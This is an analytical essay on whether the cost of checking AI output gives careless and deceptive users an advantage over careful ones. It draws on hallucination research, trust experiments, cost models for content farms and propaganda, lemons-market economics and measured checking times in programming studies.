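# Do Verification Costs Favour Careless and Deceptive Users of Generative AI?

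## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or code in response to a written request. They can write a page of fluent prose in seconds, at almost no cost to the user, but checking whether the page is right still takes time and sometimes money. Several writers have concluded from this gap that the tools are more useful to people who don't care whether the output is right, or who want to deceive others, than to people who need it to be right.

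The generation cost is what a user spends to have a model produce one output, including the effort of prompting. The verification cost is the time or money needed to find out whether one output is correct.

Suppose a model writes an 800-word article on whether the tap water in a flooded town is safe to drink. Most of it is right, but one paragraph cites a laboratory result that does not exist. An editor at the local newspaper, who will have to answer for any mistake, spends most of a morning reading the article and making calls, and cuts the paragraph after learning that nobody at the water company has heard of the result. A content farm (a website that publishes large volumes of cheap articles, usually for advertising income) publishes the same text unread, because it earns the same from advertising whether or not the result exists. A propagandist who wants the town to distrust its council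 reads the draft only for tone, leaves the invented result in, and may well ask the model for a more alarming one.

All three had the same generation cost, but only the editor took on the verification cost. The other two versions still have to be checked, whether by a resident who wants to know whether to boil the water, by the water company's press office or by a fact-checker. Readers who check for themselves also each repeat work that an editor could have done once.

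### Why wrong answers look right

Users need to check a model's outputs because the wrong ones can be hard to spot at a glance. Models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements, sources or quotations as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

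Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't, and a model can still produce a date in the right form when the correct one appeared once or never in its training text. They prove that a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misclassify statements as valid or invalid, minus some correction terms. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of them wrong.

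Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, so abstaining would be better. Human ratings also discourage admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones.

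Models have improved a great deal but still make such errors. In the September 2026 standings of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the most accurate model answered 67% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a hard test of factual knowledge. The firm separately reports a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the correct one. The best rate, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer correctly, so a low rate alone does not make it useful. Errors are also not limited to obscure facts. When the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online, several models gave them misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published on the subject. *The System Hallucination Scale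 (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Some errors will therefore remain, but their number depends partly on how models are designed.

Readers make the problem worse by treating fluent prose as a sign of care. Fluency used to be a rough sign that the writer had taken trouble over the facts, because writing well took effort. Economists call it a separating equilibrium when a signal takes enough effort that only better senders bother with it. Generative AI produces fluent text with little effort, which breaks the link between fluency and care, yet people go on trusting such text. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) calls this the "Fluency Trap".

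Experiments support this, within limits. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. When shown only the answer, they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Adding a supporting explanation raised the share of answers accepted from 57% to 66%, but raised accuracy only from 54% to 58%. Each group had only 25 people, but no form of explanation raised accuracy much above 60%.

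Experience with a bad adviser helps people less when they don't find out which of its answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38%. The assistants were told to argue for wrong answers, which made them more insistent than an ordinary mistaken article. But people who read a content farm's page about tap water seldom learn the correct answer afterwards either.

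Fluent answers also make people less likely to admit that they do not know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, and chose questions on which the model's advice would be wrong. In one of their five experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to the advice cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. When each answer won or lost ten cents, people consulted the model a little less and their correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. The experiments measure how people defer to a model, but because the advice was wrong by design, they do not estimate how often deference does harm in ordinary use.

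People who are looking for errors miss them too. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found over three rounds of evaluation that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser, and accepted well-formed wrong answers. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants could not tell machine-written news from human writing in 2,318 judgments. This finding concerns authorship rather than truth, but it means that readers cannot avoid checking by discarding anything a machine wrote.

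### Where the argument comes from

Two ideas behind the argument are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) located the essence of bullshit in "indifference to how things really are", which sets it apart from lying. The second idea is Brandolini's law, which the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed in 2013 after watching a political talk show. The law, which *Bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019) repeats, holds that refuting bullshit takes an effort "an order of magnitude bigger" than making it up, or roughly ten times as much. The factor of ten is part of the adage and was not measured.

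In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to it. They argued that its training rewarded plausible text and contained no source of truth, so users could not tell when it was wrong unless they already knew the answer. They then listed three kinds of task for which such a model is still useful: those where the user can easily check the answer, such as debugging a program; those where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction; and those for which the training text contains a source of truth, such as translation.

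They offered the list as good news, but the phrase "truth is irrelevant" doesn't specify to whom. When a novelist uses a model, neither the writer nor the reader expects the events to have happened. When the content farm publishes its water article, truth is irrelevant to the publisher but matters a good deal to a reader about to drink the water. Much of the later argument builds on this difference between publisher and reader.

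An early case had already occurred on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions and earn points and privileges for doing so. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had posted thousands of wrong answers generated by it. The answers were written in the right style, so experts had to vet them before moderators could take them down. The moderators banned ChatGPT answers. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT for Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes their explanation that the answers were "very easy to produce" and that many of the people posting them lacked the "expertise or willingness to verify" them.

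John P. Nelson, a researcher in AI ethics, put the point more generally in the February 2025 Georgia Tech essay *Generative AI is Most Useful for the Things We Care About the Least*. Nelson argued that the tools save time to the extent that the user gives up control over the result. Someone who asks for a picture of a surfing panda lets the model decide the height of the wave and the look on the panda's face, and controlling those details takes detailed instructions and revision. In the time it took to write the essay, Nelson could have generated 200 well-structured articles and posted them unread. Generative AI therefore becomes more useful "the sloppier its users are willing to be". Nelson was writing about expression, where a user can often give up control without harming anyone. In a factual article, many of the details are factual claims, and a user who leaves them to the model does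 not know whether they are true.

The software developer Glyph Lefkowitz (2026), in *Adversarial Communication*, argues from this trade-off that users of generative AI can come out ahead only by pushing the checking onto someone else. Models make mistakes in unpredictable places, so a user must check every result, and checking often takes as much work as doing the task. The person left to do the checking becomes the user's adversary and, if the move succeeds, the user's victim. Glyph's main example is a programmer who has a model write a feature too large for any colleague to review properly. The programmer gets promoted if the feature succeeds, while the reviewer gets blamed for carelessness if it fails. Students who hand in generated essays do something similar to their teachers. Glyph allows that the victim may sometimes deserve it, as when a patient automates appeals against a health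 insurer that denies claims.

This claim depends on the premise about verification costs, which Glyph asserts but does not measure. Debugging, from Narayanan and Kapoor's list, is a clear exception, because the programmer can run the corrected code and see whether the fault has gone. Where checking is that easy, an honest user can benefit with no victim. *Against Vibes* (Bowman, 2026) also starts from costs in trying to say when a generative model is useful for a task, and the answer may well differ between tasks.

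### Whom the tools favour, and in what sense

A careful user needs the output to be correct and checks it before using it. A careless user does not care whether the output is correct and does not check it. A deceptive user wants others to believe something false, about the content or about who made it.

Careless and deceptive users differ in the way Frankfurt's bullshitter and liar do. A liar must think he knows the truth in order to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter pays no attention to it. So a careless user's article may happen to be entirely correct. Deceptive users, in turn, sometimes have to check facts, since a fraudulent message that names the wrong bank will fool few recipients. A content farm that publishes under invented bylines is both careless about its content and deceptive about its authors.

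Many people fit none of these descriptions. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on model output without checking its accuracy. Some presumably did not care whether it was right, but others wanted a correct answer and trusted the model to give one, much as the participants in the film experiments did. These trusting users also avoid the effort of checking, but they then suffer from any errors or pass them on in good faith, so it would be odd to count them among those who benefit.

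The claim that the tools "favour" careless and deceptive users can mean that these users save more per task than careful ones, that they produce a growing share of all output, or that they gain reach, money or influence. People who make the argument tend to shift between these meanings, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. A content farm may save nearly the whole cost of an article that nobody ever opens. Stack Overflow received a large volume of bad answers and banned them within a week, so the episode is weak evidence about lasting gains. The experiments on trust test what people believe after experimenters show them a text, not whether the text would otherwise have reached them. Conversely, a single forged document could sway many people without noticeably increasing the total volume of text. Glyph's remark that a model would pay for itself by raising a spammer's hit rate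 from 1% to 5% is about money, and the percentages are illustrative.

Sceptics have two main replies. One is that propagandists are limited by distribution rather than production, so a propagandist who already had more material than anyone would read gains little from writing faster. The other is that AI also makes checking easier, which would reduce careful users' disadvantage.

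## How does the cost of checking change who gains?

The editor and the content farm paid the same to generate the tap-water article. How much each gains from the model depends on how long a check takes, how often the model is right and who bears the harm when it is wrong. Programmers and economists have written formulas for different parts of this problem, and together these show fairly precisely when careless and deceptive users gain more than careful, honest ones.

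### The cost of one usable output

Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, proposed a ratio for deciding whether a model saves any time:

(W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

The numerator adds up the time and money spent on one attempt, all expressed in minutes. W is the time it takes to write the prompt, I is the time the model takes to answer, C is the verification cost, counted here as checking time, and E is the price of the attempt converted into minutes of the user's working time. In the denominator, H is the time the task would take a person without the model, and P is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Someone who succeeds one time in three needs three attempts on average, so dividing by P gives the average number of minutes per success. The model saves time if the ratio is below 1 and loses time if it is above 1.

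Glyph's example uses invented numbers, deliberately chosen to favour the technology. The task takes 45 minutes by hand, while the prompt takes 5 minutes, the answer 1 minute and the check 5 minutes. The price is negligible (equivalent to 0.01 minutes), and half of the attempts succeed. The ratio is then 11.01/22.5, or 0.49, so the model halves the work. If the check takes 30 minutes instead, the ratio rises to 1.60 and doing the task by hand would be faster. With the other numbers unchanged, the model saves time only if a check takes less than about 16 minutes.

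C is zero for a careless user, who skips the check. The success rate also rises, because any output that suits the purpose will do. If that rate is 0.9, the ratio falls to 0.15. Part of that drop comes from the higher success rate rather than the missing check, so a fair comparison also gives the careful user a success rate of 0.9. With a 30-minute check, the careful user's ratio is then 0.89.

| User (illustrative numbers) | Checking time, minutes | Chance of success | Minutes per usable output | Ratio |
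|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, quick check | 5 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.49 |
| Careful, slow check | 30 | 0.5 | 72.0 | 1.60 |
| Careful, slow check, better model | 30 | 0.9 | 40.0 | 0.89 |
| Careless | 0 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 0.15 |

With the better model, the careful user saves 5 minutes out of 45 and the careless user saves 38. These figures measure time saved per task, not reach or income.

The comparison probably overstates what careless users save, because they were unlikely to have spent 45 minutes on the task before using a model. A content farm that used to reword someone else's article in 15 minutes saves only about 8 minutes by switching. A careful user who has a quick check and the better model saves 33 minutes.

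Glyph, however, expects real users to underestimate C and overestimate P. People remember the ten-minute prompt that finished a four-hour task, much as gamblers remember a jackpot, and forget the many ten-minute attempts that came before it. They also cannot judge a model's expertise by its jargon, as they might a colleague's. In a team, C includes other people's time as well, because when a junior programmer believes a wrong answer and builds on it, a senior one has to untangle the result. P is stricter than accuracy, since an attempt counts as a success only if it finishes the task without a further prompt. Glyph calls the ratio heavily simplified, and only measured checking times can show which row of the table fits a given job.

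### When a check pays for itself

The ratio takes it for granted that a careful user always checks. But a check is worth its cost only if it prevents enough damage. Let D be the damage that a wrong output does, again in minutes, and s the share of error cost borne, meaning the part of the damage that falls on the user. Let P now be the accuracy rate. Without a check, the user expects to lose (1 − P) × s × D on each output. A check that catches a share d of the errors removes that share of the loss, so it pays when

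C < d × (1 − P) × s × D

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and each uncaught error does damage worth 600 minutes. A user who bears all of the damage (s = 1) should check for up to 48 minutes. A user who bears a twentieth of it (s = 0.05) should check for no more than 2.4 minutes, which is less than most people need to read an 800-word article. A 30-minute check would still prevent 48 minutes' worth of damage on average, but nearly all of the benefit would go to other people.

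The inequality leaves out the time needed to fix any errors the check finds, and including it gives users even less reason to check. If a correct version takes 45 minutes to write by hand, the user with s = 0.05 stands to lose only 30 minutes from publishing an article known to be wrong. Even a check that took no time would not change what this user publishes. A careless user in this position comes close to being a deceptive one without having set out to mislead anybody.

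Long documents lower d. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) presents a statistical model of partial checks. In the model, if the time for checking stays the same, a longer document that passes gives less assurance, and the result is especially fragile when errors are rare. Suppose an article makes 20 claims and one is false. An editor who checks five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. In a report with 100 claims and one error, checking five gives a 5% chance.

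More reliable models also weaken the reason to check. At 99% accuracy, a user who bears all of the damage should check only if it takes no more than 4.8 minutes, down from 48. This can raise the number of errors that readers see. With a 30-minute check and a 90% accurate model, the fully responsible user checks, and about 2% of outputs go out wrong. If the model improves to 97%, the check is no longer worth the time, so the user stops checking and 3% go out wrong. The user is still better off, because saving half an hour outweighs the small extra risk, but readers who bear part of the damage may not be. For users who never checked, a better model means fewer errors.

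Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar result in a fuller model. A worker chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the answer, and the worker and the employer put different values on success and failure. In their default example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A worker of middling speed spends 2.5 units of effort doing the task by hand. If this worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile, handing the task over unchecked leaves the worker 1.1 units better off and the employer about 1.9 units worse off. A worker who is good at spotting errors delegates and checks, which leaves the worker about 2.0 units better off and the employer 1.7. Small differences in checking ability can switch a worker from one behaviour to the other, so oversight may collapse suddenly rather than decline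 gradually. The workers in the model are neither lazy nor mistaken about the odds, but a better AI can still lead some of them to delegate too much.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that, in individual decisions, people may follow an AI's advice even when they believe their own judgment is more accurate, because the small improvement isn't worth the effort of overriding the advice.

The limited survey evidence on people's checking habits fits the inequality. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults by researchers from Google and the Ad Council. About three-quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. This is compatible with the KPMG finding that most employees had relied on unchecked output, since the same person can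 do both. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own medication has both a large D and an s close to 1. The surveys provide little evidence about people who write for others.

Users with little to lose can also affect which models everyone else gets. In a numerical example from *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), low-stakes users gain 1 from a correct answer and lose 1.5 from a hallucinated one, while high-stakes users gain 3 and lose 10. A provider can use a cheap model that hallucinates 20% of the time or a more expensive one that hallucinates 13% of the time. The more expensive model is the better choice overall only when high-stakes users make up more than about a quarter of the market. Below that, providers stay with the cheap model and make up for its errors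 with more checking.

### What a propagandist saves

Propagandists can seldom skip review altogether, because someone has to see whether the drafts make the intended point in a believable voice. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled this arrangement for short social media posts. A hired writer earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, so a post costs w/L. With a model, the same person prompts for drafts and reviews them α times as fast as writing them. Each draft costs IC in computing fees, and a share p of the drafts is usable, which is the pass rate. The model is cheaper when

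(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Fees are small next to wages, so the condition is roughly α > 1/p, which means the reviewer's speed-up must exceed the number of drafts needed to get a usable one.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from press reports on Russian operations. He assumed that reviewing a draft is 2 to 10 times as fast as writing a post, based on studies of programmers with coding assistants. At the midpoints, a writer earns $5.47 an hour and produces 15 posts, so each post costs 36.5 cents. Reviewing is six times as fast, so it costs 6.1 cents a draft, and fees add about 1 cent. Using a language model therefore breaks even when about 19% of drafts are usable. Musser also drew 10,000 random combinations from the full ranges and found an average break-even rate of 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. The average is higher than the midpoint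 figure mainly because slow reviewers raise the break-even rate by more than fast ones lower it.

If 75% of drafts are usable, a post costs 9.4 cents at the midpoints. Across all the draws, the average saving at that pass rate was just over 67%, or about $3 million for a campaign of 10 million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimates that a highly reliable model saves up to 70%.

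Prices and models have changed since 2023. *VEX-Bench* (2026) found that cheap models now write a whole article for about 0.1 cent. But removing the fees would lower the midpoint threshold only from 19% to 17%, because wages make up most of the cost. Better models matter more, since they raise the pass rate and may make review unnecessary. In Musser's model, a post cost about 1 cent without review, compared with an average of 44 cents for one written by hand. In 2023 Musser thought full automation was workable mainly for campaigns meant only to distract, where no single post has to be good.

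Dividing both sides of Musser's inequality by w/L gives Glyph's ratio, so the two cases can be compared directly. In the earlier illustration, a careful user with a 30-minute check works only 1.25 times as fast as by hand, and so needs 80% of outputs to be right before the model saves anything. Musser's typical propagandist needs about 20% to be usable. Both review every draft, but the propagandist can read for tone faster than the careful user can find out whether a laboratory result exists.

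The model covers only the cost of writing. Fake accounts and ways of reaching an audience may cost an operation more than its posts do. Musser also doubts that every propaganda office tries to minimise costs, since a bureaucracy that rewards large departments may prefer to keep its writers. Monitoring by model providers adds little to propagandists' costs when they can switch to a nearly equivalent open model.

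### When readers cannot tell good work from bad

How much users earn from their output depends on whether readers, editors and buyers can tell careful work from careless work. If they can, careless work earns little, however cheap it was to make.

Suppose a good article is worth 10 to a reader and a bad one is worth 1, but readers cannot tell them apart. They will then give, in money or attention, only what the average article is worth. If a share x of articles is good, that average is 10x + (1 − x), or 1 + 9x. A good article costs 6 to make, so its maker avoids a loss only if x is at least five-ninths, or about 56%. A bad article costs 0.5 to make, so its maker has a reason to keep producing even if every article is bad.

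In a hypothetical market with 70 good articles and 30 bad ones, readers who can't tell them apart pay 7.3 for each, and makers of good articles earn a profit of 1.3 per article. Generative AI then lets makers of bad articles double their output to 60. The good share drops to 54% and the price to 5.85, so good articles sell at a loss. Once their makers stop producing them, only bad articles remain and readers pay 1. Readers would have paid more than the 6 it costs to make a good article if they could have recognised one.

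This is a version of the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers know which cars are defective and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price and owners of good cars keep them. In the paper's formal example, the market disappears altogether. Buyers value any car at one and a half times what its owner does, so both sides could gain from every sale. But at any given price, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth half the price to its owner and three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money that cheated buyers lose. The two-quality version used here follows the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which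 explains the Nobel prize Akerlof shared that year.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) applies the argument to generative AI and adds the reader's option to inspect. Inspecting is worthwhile when g × Δq is at least the cost of inspecting, where g measures, from 0 to 1, how well an inspection separates the two kinds of work, and Δq is the difference in their value. With values of 10 and 1, an inspection with g = 0.5 is worth at most 4.5. As generated text comes to look more like careful work, g falls and readers stop inspecting. Cao sorts fields by how far this has gone. Doctors still review AI-written notes because patients' safety is at stake, and lawyers check because courts punish those who don't. In scientific publishing, the volume of work is overwhelming reviewers, and content platforms pay for attention however the content was made.

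Cao uses "good work" to mean work that rests on years of human learning, which is not quite the same as accurate work. Cao accepts that displacing the more expensive human work may be efficient where AI output is as good. The evidence for the stages is a collection of examples, which do not show that good producers left because rewards had fallen.

Careful makers can also use AI, which weakens the result. If a model cut their costs by as much as in Glyph's favourable example, a good article would cost 2.9 instead of 6, and its makers would stay as long as at least 22% of articles were good. With a 30-minute check and the better model, the cost would fall only to 5.3, and they would stay only if at least 48% of articles were good. Quicker checks therefore save careful makers time and let them stay when a larger share of articles is bad.

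*Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) shows that how far a market unravels also depends on how much quality varies among its producers. Differences in their costs have a similar effect. Suppose half of the 70 good articles cost 4 to make instead of 6. When the number of bad articles doubles, the good articles that cost 6 disappear, but readers still pay 4.3 for the average article, so those that cost 4 survive. They disappear too once there are about 70 bad articles.

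Good producers can also try to signal their quality. According to the Academy, Spence's insight was that such a signal works only if it costs good senders sufficiently less than bad ones. Education can signal ability to employers even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier. In the example above, a maker of bad articles could gain 9 by passing them off as good. A signal that costs that maker 10 and a good maker 2 will therefore distinguish the two. Generative AI can remove that difference in cost, as it did for fluent prose.

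In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this effect on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Before language models spread, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved a programmer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Tailored proposals also predicted who would finish the job. Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would finish. Galdin and Silbert then used data from before the change to simulate a market in which proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total gains from trade fell by only 1%, far short of the market collapse Akerlof described.

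Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effects of an AI proposal-writing tool that the same site gave some members in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. The researchers found no change in total hiring or wages. Neither study shows that the applicants who gained were careless or deceptive, since an able programmer who writes badly would also benefit from the tool. But when employers rely more on reputation, careful newcomers lose a way to show what they can do.

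### Two cost curves

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the problem from single outputs to all the tasks in an economy, each with two costs. The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost to verify is an expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience speeds up judgment but also raises wages. An expert who works twice as fast at three times the wage makes the check 50% more expensive.

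A firm will automate a task when AI costs less than a person, but it can afford to check the result only when checking costs less than the task's budget for it. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. They expect it to widen because computing power keeps growing while human time does not. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, a firm that skips the check keeps the savings and passes much of the risk to others. Competition now pushes ordinary companies into the same position as the user with a low s.

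This forecast depends on the assumed shapes of the two curves, which the economists did not estimate from data. If tools cut the cost of verification as quickly as the cost of automation falls, the gap would not have to grow. In their model, some careful firms can also profit. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Seb Murray of MIT Sloan reports Catalini's prediction that the companies that make money will be those able to understand the risks of AI output and insure customers against them. Such a company deliberately takes on a high s, and customers pay extra because it will suffer for its mistakes.

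### Where the argument fails

Careless users have little advantage where checking is quick. If a check takes 5 minutes and the model is right nine times in ten, the careful user in the earlier illustration saves 33 minutes per task and the careless user saves 38, but the careful user's output is worth more. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted AI systems clustered in work that people can verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. This suggests that much early use suited people who wanted the right answer.

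The advantage can also disappear when users bear the damage from their own errors. On the earlier figures, the careless user saves 38 minutes on an output but faces an average of 60 minutes' worth of damage from errors. Skipping the check stops benefiting that user once they bear more than about 64% of the damage. The careful user with the 30-minute check also does badly, because the model saves only 5 minutes and the errors that the check misses cause an average of 12 minutes' worth of damage. If work written without the model contains few errors, the best choice in that case is not to use the model.

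Deception sometimes requires high-quality output too. A forged contract that has to get past a lawyer may take 10 minutes to review, and only one draft in three may succeed. With Glyph's other figures, the ratio is 1.07, so the forger loses time by using the model. Musser similarly warns that a model good enough for short posts may not save money on longer fake articles. But models also remove the stilted phrasing and repeated text that used to give foreign propagandists away, and every improvement in the pass rate reduces the time such forgeries take.

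## How much does checking cost careful users, and what do they still gain?

The checking times in the earlier examples were illustrative. Researchers have measured actual checking times mainly among programmers, whose tools log every change, and have estimated them for some other office work. Recent studies mostly suggest that careful users still save time, but only a small part of what they would save by using the output without reading it. They save far more when a machine can do the checking.

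### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known measurement found that experienced programmers lost time when they used AI. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to improve). They had worked on these projects for five years on average. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. For those tasks, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time. Another contributor typically reviewed the finished code, and the recorded time included any corrections that followed.

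Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Glyph's comparison with gamblers who remember their jackpots fits these programmers well.

The researchers also measured checking directly, by labelling screen recordings of the trial in steps of about ten seconds. Programmers spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output. That is roughly 11 minutes of a task that took about 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 by hand. Without those 11 minutes the task would still have taken 108, so reviewing alone does not explain the slowdown. Programmers also had to write prompts and wait for answers, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. In Glyph's ratio, the low success rate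 probably hurt them at least as much as the verification cost. However, the 9% underestimates checking, because Becker and colleagues counted testing and debugging separately.

These results describe people using early-2025 tools on projects they knew very well. METR's later measurements mostly point to a gain. In August 2025 it began a second trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and 4% for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the plausible range runs from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

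Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these figures unreliable and probably too low. By then many programmers did not want to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once (models that carry out many steps on their own) struggled to say how long each task had taken. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also described holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

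METR's other estimates from 2026 are higher, but they count less of the time spent checking. For one of them, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated that it made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. The method counted a person's time only in ten-minute windows in which they had typed something, so it would have left out long stretches of silent reading. A model estimated how long the work would have taken by hand, and its estimates were usually higher than the staff's. METR regards the result as a soft upper limit.

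METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking about speed and value separately, but did not measure checking time. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks that it makes quick but that were never worth much, such as building an attractive dashboard for data they could have read in a table. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's staff, who knew how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains in value.

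Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the gain from the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that, a standard economic formula puts their total output at the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times its earlier level. This assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Kwa warns that AI code may be wordier or less useful, and that researchers who work very fast may "no longer have time to read any code". Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

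A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and the team tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the current acceleration. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

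### More code for colleagues to review

Measuring how fast one person works leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing the result. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used logs from an analytics platform for engineering teams to study 718 companies, comparing those that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents increased the lines of code written by 30% and the number of submissions for review by 23%. But reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed revision. The number of finished pieces of work rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The measurements of checking come from logs rather than anyone's memory, but logs can't show how much of a long review someone spent reading.

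*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Successive generations of AI tools together raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The economists attribute the difference to work that still needs people, such as review, but they inferred this from the pattern rather than timing reviews. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* adds that more releases reached the popular app stores without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The tools therefore increased output more than reach, even among developers who showed no sign of wanting to deceive.

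### An expert who reviews a model's work

The most detailed estimate for work outside programming comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Experienced professionals compared models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks analysed for time and cost, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work by hand, and a grader needed 109 minutes to review it.

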